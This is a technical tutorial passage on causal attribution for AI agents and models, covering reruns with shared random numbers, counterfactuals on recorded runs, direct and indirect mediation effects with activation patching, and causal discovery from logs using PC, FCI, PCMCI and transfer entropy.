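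The replacement should usually be something that could occur in real use. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study the inside of neural networks, sets parts of a network to values they would take on another input. Using noise or constants instead can produce states that the network never reaches by itself. If a blue light made the corridor agent turn right, that would show that the light can affect the turn, but the agent might respond only because blue was new to it. The same concern applies to edits of a model's written reasoning. Artificial inputs are more useful to an auditor worried about attacks, since attackers can also choose strange inputs.

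### Choosing the outcome and the horizon

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates an agent's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour and the agent's predictions of those consequences. An input can affect one of these without affecting the others, so the result of a test can depend on which of the three it measures.

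The action is the simplest outcome to compare, but it can stay the same when the probabilities behind it change. If a different light lowered the probability of a left turn from 0.95 to 0.80, an agent that always took its most probable action would still turn left. Comparing the action probabilities would show the difference, and it also takes fewer runs. The corridor agent's memory isn't random, so one run with each colour gives exactly 0.95 and 0.05. An auditor without access to the probabilities has to estimate them from repeated runs.

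The *return*, which is the total reward over a run, includes consequences that appear only later. It can also change with things that the agent ignores, such as the pests that reduce a crop's yield without affecting the watering, and it can stay the same when we change an input that the agent uses. Suppose a reward of 1 lies on the left after a green light and on the right after a red one. If we change the light from green to red and move the reward to match, the agent still earns 0.95 on average. If we leave the reward on the left, the average return falls to 0.05.

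An auditor who chooses the return as the outcome to compare should measure it in the rerun, not rely on the agent's estimate of it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey et al., 2023) points out that hiding a feature from the function that predicts reward does not change the policy, so the resulting score omits the effect of anything the agent would have done differently without the feature.

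The rerun has to last long enough for the influence to appear. The corridor agent walks forward for the first ten steps whatever the colour, so a test that stopped at step 9 would find nothing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes a tool, TraceElephant, that alters the input at a step and observes three further steps, so it would miss an effect that first appeared at the fourth. Running whole episodes avoids this but takes more compute, and unrelated randomness builds up during the run. Recording the outcome at several points in each run shows when the effect appears and whether it lasts.

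### Sharing random numbers between runs

Much of the difference between two runs can be luck. To reduce it, we can run the original and the changed version in pairs and give both members of a pair the same random numbers. Let *Y*₀ be the outcome with the original input and *Y*₁ the outcome with the replacement. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference over *M* pairs:

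[Var(*Y*₁) + Var(*Y*₀) − 2 Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀)] / *M*

The covariance is zero for independent runs. Shared random numbers tend to make the two outcomes alike, which makes the covariance positive and reduces the variance of their difference.

Take a faint light that raises the chance of a left turn only from 0.50 to 0.55. As before, the agent turns left when a random number *U* between 0 and 1 falls below that chance. The variance for one pair is:

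- with independent runs, 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.4975
- with the same *U* in both runs, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, because the turns differ only when *U* lies between 0.50 and 0.55

For a standard error of 0.01, we would need 4,975 independent pairs but only 475 pairs that share *U*. Sharing *U* helps less with the original light, lowering the variance only from 0.095 to 0.090, because the light's effect is so large that most pairs differ anyway.

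Savings in practice also vary. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing different models on the same prompts took up to 75 per cent fewer samples when the models shared random numbers. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026), sharing the environment's random draws removed 69 per cent of the average spread between rollouts from the same state.

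*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies runs of a tool-using agent that share tool faults and grading errors while the agent's own choices stay independent. Sharing removes the part of the variance that those faults and errors explain. If they explain three-quarters of it, independent runs require four times as many comparisons for the same precision. Sharing helps only with estimating differences between runs. It makes an estimate of the average reward worse, because the same faults and errors affect every run.

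Starting both runs from the same random seed may not be enough. Buffalo and colleagues describe a simulated epidemic that draws random numbers in a fixed order. If person 1 is infected, the program uses the first number for the infection, the second for the incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation time and uses the second number for person 2. Person 2's result can then change even though the vaccine has no effect on them. An agent that paused after a red light could shift its random numbers in the same way.

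One remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2". Without this, averages over many independent seeds are still correct, but the reduction in variance is unreliable and comparisons of individual runs are meaningless.

Language models add two difficulties. The first is that the same prompt can produce different text even when the model always picks its most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to servers that process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Mahale cites a measurement in which 1,000 completions of one prompt produced 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Experimenters therefore need to rerun the unchanged input, as with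 the résumé summaries.

The other difficulty is that the same random number can select different tokens once the two texts differ. Mahale simulated pairs of next-token distributions that differed in 18 per cent of their probability. The best possible method of matching the draws picks the same token 82 per cent of the time. Reusing the random number picked the same token 63 per cent of the time in a test with 32 possible tokens, and 0.4 per cent in a test with 100,000. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use a *Gumbel-max* sampler, which adds a separate random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. In the second run, the sampler keeps the original token unless another has become more probable relative to the original.

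### One recorded run or an average over many

An average effect describes what the input usually does. After a failure, an investigator may instead want to know whether one recorded run would have ended differently, which is a counterfactual question. Confusing the two can make an irrelevant step look important.

Mahale shows this with a chain of four steps: an idle step, a retrieval, another idle step and a tool call. The retrieval returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The tool call copies that value 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values, and the idle steps affect nothing. In the recorded run, the retrieval and the tool call both returned 1, so the outcome was 1.

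Suppose we redraw the first idle step and let the rest of the run continue with fresh random numbers. The retrieval is now random again, so the average outcome is 0.50. Compared with the recorded 1, the idle step appears to have an effect of −0.50, exactly the same as the retrieval. There are two ways to correct this:

- Mahale keeps the recorded random numbers for the later steps. The idle step then has an effect of zero and the retrieval still has −0.50.
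- *ReplayRCA* compares the changed runs with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues with fresh randomness. In Mahale's chain, this would give the idle step 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 and the retrieval 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45.

The first method answers the question about the recorded run, and the second gives an average over ways the run could have continued.

A counterfactual effect of zero can still be misleading. In one run in ten, the recorded random number makes the tool call return the opposite of the retrieval. The outcome is the average of the two, so it is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, and changing the retrieval has no effect on that run. Over many runs, changing the retrieval from 0 to 1 raises the average outcome from 0.05 to 0.95.

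### When a recorded run stops informing its counterfactual

If nobody saved the random numbers, an investigator has to infer them from what happened. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2025) shows that this inference can fail as the counterfactual run diverges from the recorded one. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Kazemi and colleagues ask how a recorded run would have gone with different actions, using the Gumbel-max method to choose each next state.

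Suppose an agent on a slippery floor had a 0.9 chance of reaching square A and a 0.1 chance of sliding to square B, and it slid to B. This is evidence that the random number for B was high compared with the one for A. If the agent had been somewhere else at that moment, with an equal chance of reaching A or B, it would therefore certainly have reached B. But if it could only have reached squares C or D, with a 0.5 chance of each, we would learn nothing about their random numbers from the slide to B, and the chances would stay the same.

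Kazemi and colleagues prove in general that when the recorded move and the alternative move have no possible next state in common, the counterfactual probabilities equal those of a fresh run. An investigator could then present the result as an explanation of one patient's treatment when it describes any patient in that state.

To prevent this, they restrict how far the alternative run may depart from the record. The record has *1-step influence* on a move if that move and the one recorded at the same time could lead to at least one of the same states. It has *k-step influence* if a path of *k* steps from that move includes at least one move on which the record has 1-step influence. Their algorithm removes moves that could take the run outside the chosen limit, then looks for the best policy that uses only the remaining moves.

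In a 4 × 4 grid, the recorded agent fell into a trap at step 3 of an 11-step run. The algorithm found no improvement with *k* at 6 or less, because every permitted path led back to the trap, but with *k* at 7 or more the agent could reach the goal. In a simulated epidemic that began with one infected person, the recorded policy never vaccinated anyone. Without the limit, the best single change was to vaccinate that person at the start. This ended the epidemic, but the record then had no influence on the rest of the run. For a simulated sepsis patient who died, better outcomes also required moving far from the record.

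The limit is fairly weak when *k* is large, since the alternative run needs only one point of contact with the record. The method also requires the true transition probabilities, which are rarely available outside a simulator. Saving every random number would determine the outcome of the alternative run, but once the two runs had completely separated, that outcome would depend on numbers that did not affect the recorded run.

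### What a rerun leaves open

Rerunning the corridor shows that the light matters, but not how. The effect could be 0.90 because the agent remembers the colour, drifts toward a wall or does both. The light is off at step 10, so its influence must be indirect. For an input that stays visible until the decision, the same result could come from a direct effect, an indirect one or a mixture. A total effect near zero could also come from two opposing paths whose effects nearly cancel, as with the contraceptive pill.

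To separate the paths, an experimenter has to change the input while controlling a mediator. Replaying the recorded memory is useful here because it blocks the path through memory.

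## Splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts

Suppose the corridor's light now stays on until the junction, so at step 10 the agent both sees the colour and remembers it. Rerunning the corridor with the other colour gives the combined effect of sight and memory. To separate the two effects, we can show the agent one colour and give it the memory from a run with the other.

Let *a* be the changed input (a green light) and *a*′ the baseline (a red one). *M*(*a*) is the memory the agent has at step 10 after a green light, and *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) is the outcome when the light is green but the memory comes from a red run. The outcome here is the probability of a left turn. We run the agent once with each colour and save both memories, then repeat step 10 with the memories exchanged. When the mediator is an activation inside a neural network, researchers call this kind of exchange *patching*.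 Suppose the four runs give these results:

| Run | Light at step 10 | Memory at step 10 | Chance of a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) | green | green | 0.9 |
| *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) | green | red | 0.3 |
| *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) | red | green | 0.4 |
| *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*′)) | red | red | 0.1 |

All the effects are differences between these numbers:

- The total effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
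- The *pure direct effect* changes the light and keeps the red memory: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.
- The *pure indirect effect* keeps the light red and changes the memory: 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.
- The *interaction* is the part of the total effect that appears only when both change: 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3.
- The *total indirect effect* keeps the light green and puts the memory back to red: 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

The total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Similarly, the total direct effect, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, is the pure direct effect plus the interaction. We can therefore split the total effect of 0.8 into 0.2 direct and 0.6 indirect, or into 0.5 direct and 0.3 indirect. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) presents these splits side by side. They differ only in whether the interaction is counted as indirect or direct. The interaction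 occurs only when both changes are made, so neither split is more correct than the other.

For the original light, which went off after step 0, the four results are 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05. The interaction is zero, which is why the direct and indirect effects added up to the total.

The interaction also depends on the scale on which we measure the outcome. Suppose the four probabilities were 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1. The interaction would be 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.1. But the odds of a left turn would be 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9, so each change would triple the odds whether or not the other had happened. If we measured the outcome in log odds, the interaction would be zero.

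### Two quantities called the "natural indirect effect"

Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the pure indirect effect, which is 0.3 in our example. The statistician VanderWeele uses the same name for the total indirect effect, which is 0.6. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out the conflict and follows VanderWeele, because the usual way of patching language models measures the total indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the problem by adding "pure" or "total" to the name. A paper reports the pure indirect effect if it holds the input at its baseline value while the mediator varies, and the total indirect effect if it holds the input at its changed value.

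Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, objects to VanderWeele's usage. Pearl argues that an indirect effect should describe a change from the baseline to the new input, as the total and direct effects do. The total indirect effect instead describes undoing part of that change, starting from the new input.

Both quantities are useful, though. Pearl describes one as the part of the response *owed* to mediation. If an engineer stopped the agent's memory from responding to the light, the light's effect would fall by 0.6. He describes the other as the part that mediation alone can *explain*. If the engineer changed only the memory, the chance of a left turn would rise by 0.3.

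### When one measure is zero

Either indirect effect can be zero even when the mediator matters. For example, one agent might turn left only if it both sees and remembers green (AND), while another might turn left if it does either (OR).

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Green light, green memory | 1 | 1 |
| Green light, red memory | 0 | 1 |
| Red light, green memory | 0 | 1 |
| Red light, red memory | 0 | 0 |
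| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 |
| Total indirect effect | 1 | 0 |

For the AND agent, both pure effects are zero even though the light completely determines the turn. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins affect the disease alone.

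For the OR agent, the total indirect effect is zero because if we replace the green memory with a red one, the agent still sees the green light and turns left. But the green memory alone is also enough to make it turn left. An auditor who only tried replacing the memory would miss this.

Measuring both indirect effects solves the problem in these two cases, but not when influence is spread across several mediators. Suppose an agent stores the colour in three memory cells and turns by majority vote. Changing one cell to green in a red run leaves two red votes, and changing one cell to red in a green run leaves two green votes. Each cell therefore has a pure and a total indirect effect of zero, even though all the light's influence passes through the three cells. We have to change at least two cells together to detect this influence.

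Averages can also hide an indirect effect. If a green memory raises the chance of a left turn by 0.3 in half of the corridors and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the average effect is zero. Reporting the effect for each corridor avoids this.

### Setting the mediator to a chosen value

The *controlled direct effect* is the effect of changing the input while the mediator stays at a value *m* that the experimenter chooses:

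controlled direct effect at *m* = *Y*(*a*, *m*) − *Y*(*a*′, *m*)

The controlled direct effect can vary with *m*. It is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 with a red memory and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 with a green one. These equal the pure and total direct effects, respectively, because the agent's memory always matches the light in ordinary runs. But *m* can also be a value that neither colour would produce. If an agent with a blank memory turns left with probability 0.8 when it sees green and 0.2 when it sees red, the controlled direct effect is 0.6.

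The controlled direct effect is the better measure when someone plans to fix the mediator at a particular value. If an engineer wipes the agent's memory before the junction, the light will still change the chance of a left turn by 0.6. The pure direct effect of 0.2 would underestimate this change because it describes an agent whose red memory counteracts the green light.

Pearl gives the example of a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's pure direct effect is zero for this patient, because they take no aspirin without treatment, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin to everyone on the drug needs the controlled effect.

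Suppose the drug causes headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, and the manufacturer instead wants to know how well the drug would work without this side effect. Patients would still take aspirin for other reasons, in different amounts, so no single value of *m* describes them all. The pure direct effect answers the manufacturer's question because it measures the drug's effect when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would take if untreated.

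The same distinction applies to the hiring pipeline, where one model summarises a résumé and another scores the summary. Suppose the scoring model also sees the applicant's name. If the employer gives that model the same blank summary for every applicant, the name's remaining influence on the score is a controlled direct effect. If the employer instead puts a standard name on every résumé the summarising model reads, the summaries will still differ between applicants. The name's remaining influence is then the pure direct effect, with the standard name as the baseline.

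We can't obtain an indirect effect by subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect. Suppose an agent responds to a light only when a switch is on, and the switch is on in every run. The light's total effect is 0.8, and its controlled direct effect with the switch off is zero. Subtracting gives 0.8, but the light's indirect effect through the switch is zero because the light never changes the switch.

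### When some of the runs are impossible

A doctor can't carry out *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) on a patient. Once the patient has taken the drug, the doctor can't find out how much aspirin they would have taken without it, because, as Pearl puts it, "there is no way to rerun history". Researchers have to estimate the average result of the missing run from people who each received one treatment. An effect is *identified* if the available data and a set of assumptions determine it.

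*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four assumptions that identify the pure and total effects. Three of them rule out hidden common causes:

- of the input and the outcome
- of the input and the mediator
- of the mediator and the outcome

Pearl's example is a training programme that leads students to do more homework and pass more exams. Assigning students to the programme at random removes any hidden common cause of the programme and the other two variables, but not a common cause of homework and exam results, such as intelligence. To handle that, researchers would have to measure intelligence and adjust for it, or assign homework at random too.

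The fourth assumption is *cross-world independence*. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, write it as:

*Y*(*a*, *m*) is independent of *M*(*a*′), for every value *m*

For the students, this assumption means that the exam result a student would get in the programme with a given amount of homework is independent of how much homework that student would do outside it. No student is both in the programme and outside it, so researchers can't observe both quantities for the same student. Even randomising both the programme and the homework can't guarantee that the two are independent. The controlled direct effect doesn't need this assumption, so it may be the only direct effect that an experiment can estimate.

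If all four assumptions hold, the average result of the missing run is:

average of *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) = Σₘ E[*Y* | *a*, *m*] × P(*m* | *a*′)

The formula takes the average outcome for each value of the mediator under the changed input, then weights it by how common that value is at baseline. In Pearl's invented data, 75 per cent of students in the programme do more than three hours of homework a week, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The pass rates are:

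| | More than three hours | Three hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| In the programme | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Not in the programme | 0.30 | 0.20 |

We can use these figures to calculate all four averages:

- programme, with its usual homework: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70
- programme, with the homework students would do outside it: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.56
- no programme, with the homework students would do in it: 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.275
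- no programme, with its usual homework: 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.24

The total effect of 0.46 is the sum of a pure direct effect of 0.32 and a total indirect effect of 0.14. The pure indirect effect is 0.035, so getting students to do more homework without the programme would achieve little. But the programme would lose about 30 per cent of its effect if it didn't increase homework.

These results depend heavily on the fourth assumption. Andrews and Didelez give a formula for the range of direct effects that remain possible without it. For Pearl's data, the pure direct effect could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.56, so we couldn't be sure it was positive.

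Andrews and Didelez also describe how the assumption could fail without an ordinary common cause. They consider the effect of knee surgery on quality of life, with walking speed as the mediator, and imagine a gene that damages the knee and slows walking in people who don't have surgery. In people who do, the artificial knee removes that problem, but the gene causes scarring, which lowers their quality of life. The gene links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, but it isn't an ordinary common cause because it doesn't affect both walking speed and quality of life within either group.

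In an extreme version of this example, the formula gives half the correct figure. Suppose half of all patients carry the gene, and without surgery all the non-carriers but none of the carriers would walk at normal speed. After surgery, half of each group walk at normal speed, and a patient has a good quality of life only if they walk at normal speed and don't carry the gene. If every patient had surgery but kept the walking speed they would have had without it, all the non-carriers, or 50 per cent of patients, would have a good quality of life. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent.

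Some researchers avoid the assumption by changing the question. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) presents a theory of mediation that future randomised trials could test. As *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) explains, the approach divides the treatment into two components that an experimenter could set separately, one for the direct effect and one for the indirect.

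We can do this in the corridor by showing a green light from step 0 to step 9 and a red one at step 10. If the earlier light affects the turn only through memory, this gives *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) without access to the agent's memory. In the hiring pipeline, an auditor could give one name to the summarising model and another to the scoring model. The method fails if a component acts through a route the experimenter didn't expect. For example, if the earlier light also made the agent drift toward a wall, the result would include the effect of the agent's position.

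### Effects along one path

Now suppose the light goes off after step 0 again, and the agent writes itself a note on the way to the junction. It uses both the note and its memory to choose a turn:

- light → memory
- memory → note → turn
- memory → turn

The part of the light's influence that passes through the note is a *path-specific effect*, the effect of an input along some of its paths while the others behave as they would at baseline. Pearl defines it by choosing which arrows carry the change. Here, the arrow from memory to note carries the memory from a green run, while the arrow from memory to turn carries the memory from a red run.

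The calculation therefore uses two values of the same memory. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) calls a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, like a witness who changes their story. The input affects a recanting witness along a path we want to include, and the recanting witness then affects the outcome along both a path we want to include and one we want to exclude.

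Avin and colleagues prove that experiments on separate runs can't, in general, identify the path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness, even if the experimenters can set every variable in the graph. Experiments can identify it if there is no recanting witness and no hidden common cause.

Their proof uses two models that give the same results in every experiment but have different path-specific effects. In this simplified version, the agent's memory is unreliable. Each row of the table covers a third of all runs and shows what the memory would be after each colour of light.

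| Share of runs | Model 1: after green | Model 1: after red | Model 2: after green | Model 2: after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | green | red | green | red |
| 1/3 | green | red | green | green |
| 1/3 | red | green | red | red |

In both models, the memory is green in two-thirds of runs after a green light and one-third after a red light. Suppose the agent copies its memory into the note, then turns left if either the note or the memory is green. The light's total effect is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 in both models. Experiments that set the memory or the note also give the same results in both.

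To find the effect through the note, we combine the note from a green run with the memory from a red one. In model 1, one of the two is always green, so the agent always turns left. In model 2, both are red in a third of runs, so it turns left two-thirds of the time. In ordinary red runs, the agent turns left one-third of the time under either model. Subtracting this baseline gives a path-specific effect of 2/3 in model 1 and 1/3 in model 2.

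Recording the memory in every run doesn't help, because each record shows the memory after only one colour and the calculation needs it after both. Statisticians face the same problem when the input affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Andrews and Didelez explain that the pure and total effects are then not identified in general, even if researchers measure that common cause.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the rule with AZT, a drug for AIDS patients. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. If we exclude the influence of antibiotics on survival, pneumonia is a recanting witness and the effect is not identified. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so they are not a recanting witness when we exclude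 the influence of painkillers.

Linear models are an exception because the effect along a path is the product of the effects of its arrows, which researchers can estimate in separate experiments.

### Software that we can reset

Andrews and Didelez note that checking cross-world independence would require observing a person under one treatment, returning everything to its earlier state, and then observing the same person under the other. This is rarely possible with people but easy with a neural network whose weights and starting state we have saved.

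If the network is deterministic and we can read and change its activations, we can perform the missing run instead of estimating it. We compute *M*(*a*′), insert it into a run with input *a*, and record the outcome. Hidden common causes are not a problem, because we choose both the input and the mediator's value.

We can do this calculation even when there is a recanting witness, by saving the note from the green run and inserting it into the red run, where the memory is still red. If the memory is random, as in the two models above, we also need to use the same random numbers for both colours. Handling recanting witnesses matters for language models because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the connections that carry information past each layer of a transformer create one for every component.

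The mediator has to include everything we want to count as indirect. If we exchange only half of the agent's memory, any influence through the other half counts as direct. The exchange may also create combinations of input and memory that are as unrealistic as a blue light in the corridor. For example, when the light stays on, an agent with a reliable memory never sees green while remembering red.

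A deployed system is harder to test. An auditor of the customer-support agent that issues refunds may not be able to read the model's activations or restore the order records and other services to their earlier state. The company may also have updated the model since the run. The auditor could still swap visible text, such as the agent's plan, if the company allows new runs from that point.

An auditor who has only records of past runs must rely on assumptions like those in medical studies, such as that no hidden factor affects both the plan and the outcome. These assumptions may be false. For example, the difficulty of a request may be missing from the records but cause both long plans and failures.

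## Working from logs when nothing can be rerun

Suppose the corridor agent no longer exists and an auditor has only a log of 2,000 past runs. Each row gives the colour of the light, the colour of the wall, the agent's memory at step 10 and which way it turned. *Causal discovery* algorithms use statistical patterns in records like these to infer which variables affect which.

This agent's memory is slightly unreliable and holds the wrong colour in one run in ten. The light goes off after step 0.

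| Light | Memory at step 10 | Runs | Left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | 900 | 855 (95%) |
| green | red | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| red | green | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| red | red | 900 | 45 (5%) |

The agent turned left in 86 per cent of runs with a green light and 14 per cent of runs with a red one. But when its memory was green, it turned left 95 per cent of the time, whichever colour the light was, and when its memory was red, it turned left 5 per cent of the time. The light and the turn are therefore statistically dependent, but they become independent once we know the latent state, here the memory, which is the statistical sign of full mediation.

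An analyst who *conditions on* the memory, comparing only runs with the same memory, therefore finds that the light has no effect, as direct attribution does. Analysts often control for as many variables as they can, but controlling for a mediator removes the influence they are looking for. It is better to compare runs both with and without conditioning on the memory. The unconditioned comparison shows whether the light affects the turn, provided that nothing else affects both. Conditioning on the memory then shows whether the light also affects the turn by another route.

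### Building a graph from independence tests

The PC algorithm gets its name from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It needs a table of independent rows, with a column for each variable, and a statistical test of independence. It works as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent.
3. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent given one of their neighbours, then given two neighbours, and so on.
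4. Look for cases where A and B both link to C but not to each other. If A and B became independent without conditioning on C, draw arrows from both into C.
5. Add any other arrows that these ones imply.

In the corridor log, PC removes the wall's links in step 2. It removes the link between the light and the turn in step 3, because they are independent given the memory. The remaining links connect the light to the memory and the memory to the turn, so the light may still influence the turn through the memory.

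The result has no arrows because the log would show the same independences if the memory affected both the light and the turn. We can rule that out because the light came first. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) explains that without such knowledge, an analyst needs further assumptions or interventions to determine the remaining directions.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists the usual assumptions:

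- The *causal Markov condition* holds: if the graph implies that two variables are independent given some others, they are independent in the data.
- The *faithfulness assumption* is the reverse: if variables are independent in the data, the graph's structure implies it.
- The data include every common cause of the recorded variables.
- The graph has no cycles.

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) uses the same kind of data but allows for hidden common causes. It draws a double-headed arrow between two variables when they share a hidden cause and neither affects the other. It puts a circle at the end of a link when the data don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there.

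Suppose the builder usually matched the wall's colour to the light's, and the log leaves out the light. The wall and the memory are then correlated. Suppose the log also records paint shortages, which affect only the wall, and memory faults, which affect only the memory. If the wall affected the memory, shortages would be correlated with the memory. If the memory affected the wall, faults would be correlated with the wall. Neither correlation appears, so FCI draws wall ↔ memory. If the log recorded only the wall and the memory, FCI would leave a circle at both ends of the edge.

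### Recordings over time

Some logs are one long recording of the same variables at every step. PCMCI is a version of PC for such data. The analyst also chooses a *maximum lag*, the longest delay at which one variable may affect another. According to *Causal Graph Fuzzy LLMs* (2025), PCMCI first uses independence tests to pick out the likely causes of each variable from the earlier values of all the variables. It then tests each possible link again, conditioning on the likely causes of both variables. This second stage helps because successive values in a recording tend to be similar, which can make unrelated variables appear linked.

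PCMCI assumes that the same links hold throughout the recording. It therefore suits an agent that makes the same kind of decision at every step, such as the crop-watering controller. It is a poor fit for the corridor, where the light appears once and the agent turns once.

A maximum lag that is too short produces false zeros. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) uses a game in which a door opens three steps after an agent operates it. The recovered graph contained none of this mechanism when the maximum lag was below three steps, and about 60 per cent of it when the maximum lag was three or more.

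Setting the maximum lag too high does less harm than setting it too low. In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) tested ten time-series methods on simulated data. PCMCI's average error score rose from 0.60 to 0.87 when the maximum lag was too short, but only to 0.68 when it was too long.

*Granger causality* is a simpler idea. One variable Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other, beyond what the other's own past provides. Analysts usually test this by comparing two linear regressions. *Transfer entropy* measures the improvement in bits and doesn't require a linear relationship. In the form that Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use, the transfer entropy from *Y* to *X* is:

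average of [log₂ *p*(*x* | past of *X*, *Y* and *Z*) − log₂ *p*(*x* | past of *X* and *Z*)]

Here *Z* is everything else that the analyst includes. The choice of *Z* can determine the result. If the builder matched the wall to the light in 90 per cent of runs, the corridor log gives these values for the turn:

| Source | Also included | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Light | nothing | 0.42 bits |
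| Light | memory | 0 |
| Wall | nothing | 0.25 bits |
| Wall | light | 0 |

The wall scores 0.25 bits, although repainting it would change nothing. Of the two inputs that score zero, only the light influences the turn. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) points out that both measures generally concern prediction, not the effects of interventions. *CASPIAN* (2026), which calculates transfer entropy from the logs of language-model agents, accordingly defines "causal influence" as a kind of predictive dependence.

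Goodall and colleagues applied transfer entropy to conversations between people by measuring how much better a language model predicted one speaker's words when it could use another speaker's earlier messages. In 300 conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the average was 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the listener and 0.05 in the other direction. The measure is designed to isolate direct flow, so it would miss some of what speaker A contributes to speaker C's words through speaker B's replies, because the model sees B's replies whether or not it sees A's messages.

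| Method | Takes in | Returns | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Independent rows | A graph, with some links undirected | Markov condition, faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no cycles |
| FCI | Independent rows | A graph that can show hidden common causes | Markov condition, faithfulness, no cycles |
| PCMCI | A recording and a maximum lag | A graph with a delay on each arrow | Markov condition, faithfulness, no hidden common causes, stable links, no effects within a step |
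| Granger causality | A recording and a maximum lag | Whether one variable helps predict another | For a causal reading: no hidden common causes, a long enough lag, a suitable regression |
| Transfer entropy | A recording and a maximum lag | The improvement in prediction, in bits | For a causal reading: no hidden common causes, a long enough lag, accurate probability estimates |

### A mediator measured badly

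Conditioning on a mediator can also produce a false direct effect if the log records the mediator inaccurately. Suppose an input *x* affects an action *y* only through a latent state *h*, and the log contains a noisy reading *m* instead of *h* itself:

- *h* = *a*·*x* + *u*
- *y* = *b*·*h*
- *m* = *h* + *e*

Here *u* is variation in the state that the input doesn't cause, *e* is the error in the reading, and *x*, *u* and *e* are independent. The true direct effect of *x* on *y* is zero. An analyst who regresses *y* on *x* and *m* gets a different answer:

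1. With *x* fixed, the reading varies with *u* + *e* and the action varies with *b*·*u*. The slope on *m* is therefore *br*, where *r* = Var(*u*)/(Var(*u*) + Var(*e*)).
2. Raising *x* by one unit raises *y* by *ab* in total and raises *m* by *a*.
3. The regression attributes *a* × *br* of the increase in *y* to the reading. It attributes the remaining *ab*(1 − *r*) directly to *x*.

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, the false direct effect is 0.2. More data only makes the estimate of 0.2 more precise, so with enough data, PC would keep a false link between the input and the action.

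A reading that looks very accurate can still cause this error. If Var(*x*) = 9, Var(*u*) = 0.8 and Var(*e*) = 0.2, the true state accounts for 9.8 of the reading's total variance of 10, or 98 per cent, but *r* is still 0.8 because most of that 9.8 comes from the input.

If the state is an exact function of the input, *u* is zero. Any error in the reading then makes *r* zero, and the whole effect appears to be direct. If the reading is perfect, *m* always equals *ax*, so the regression can't separate the effect of *m* on *y* from the effect of *x*. Likewise, if the corridor agent's memory never failed, the log would contain no runs with a green light and a red memory. No number of such runs would show whether the light acted through the memory or by another route.

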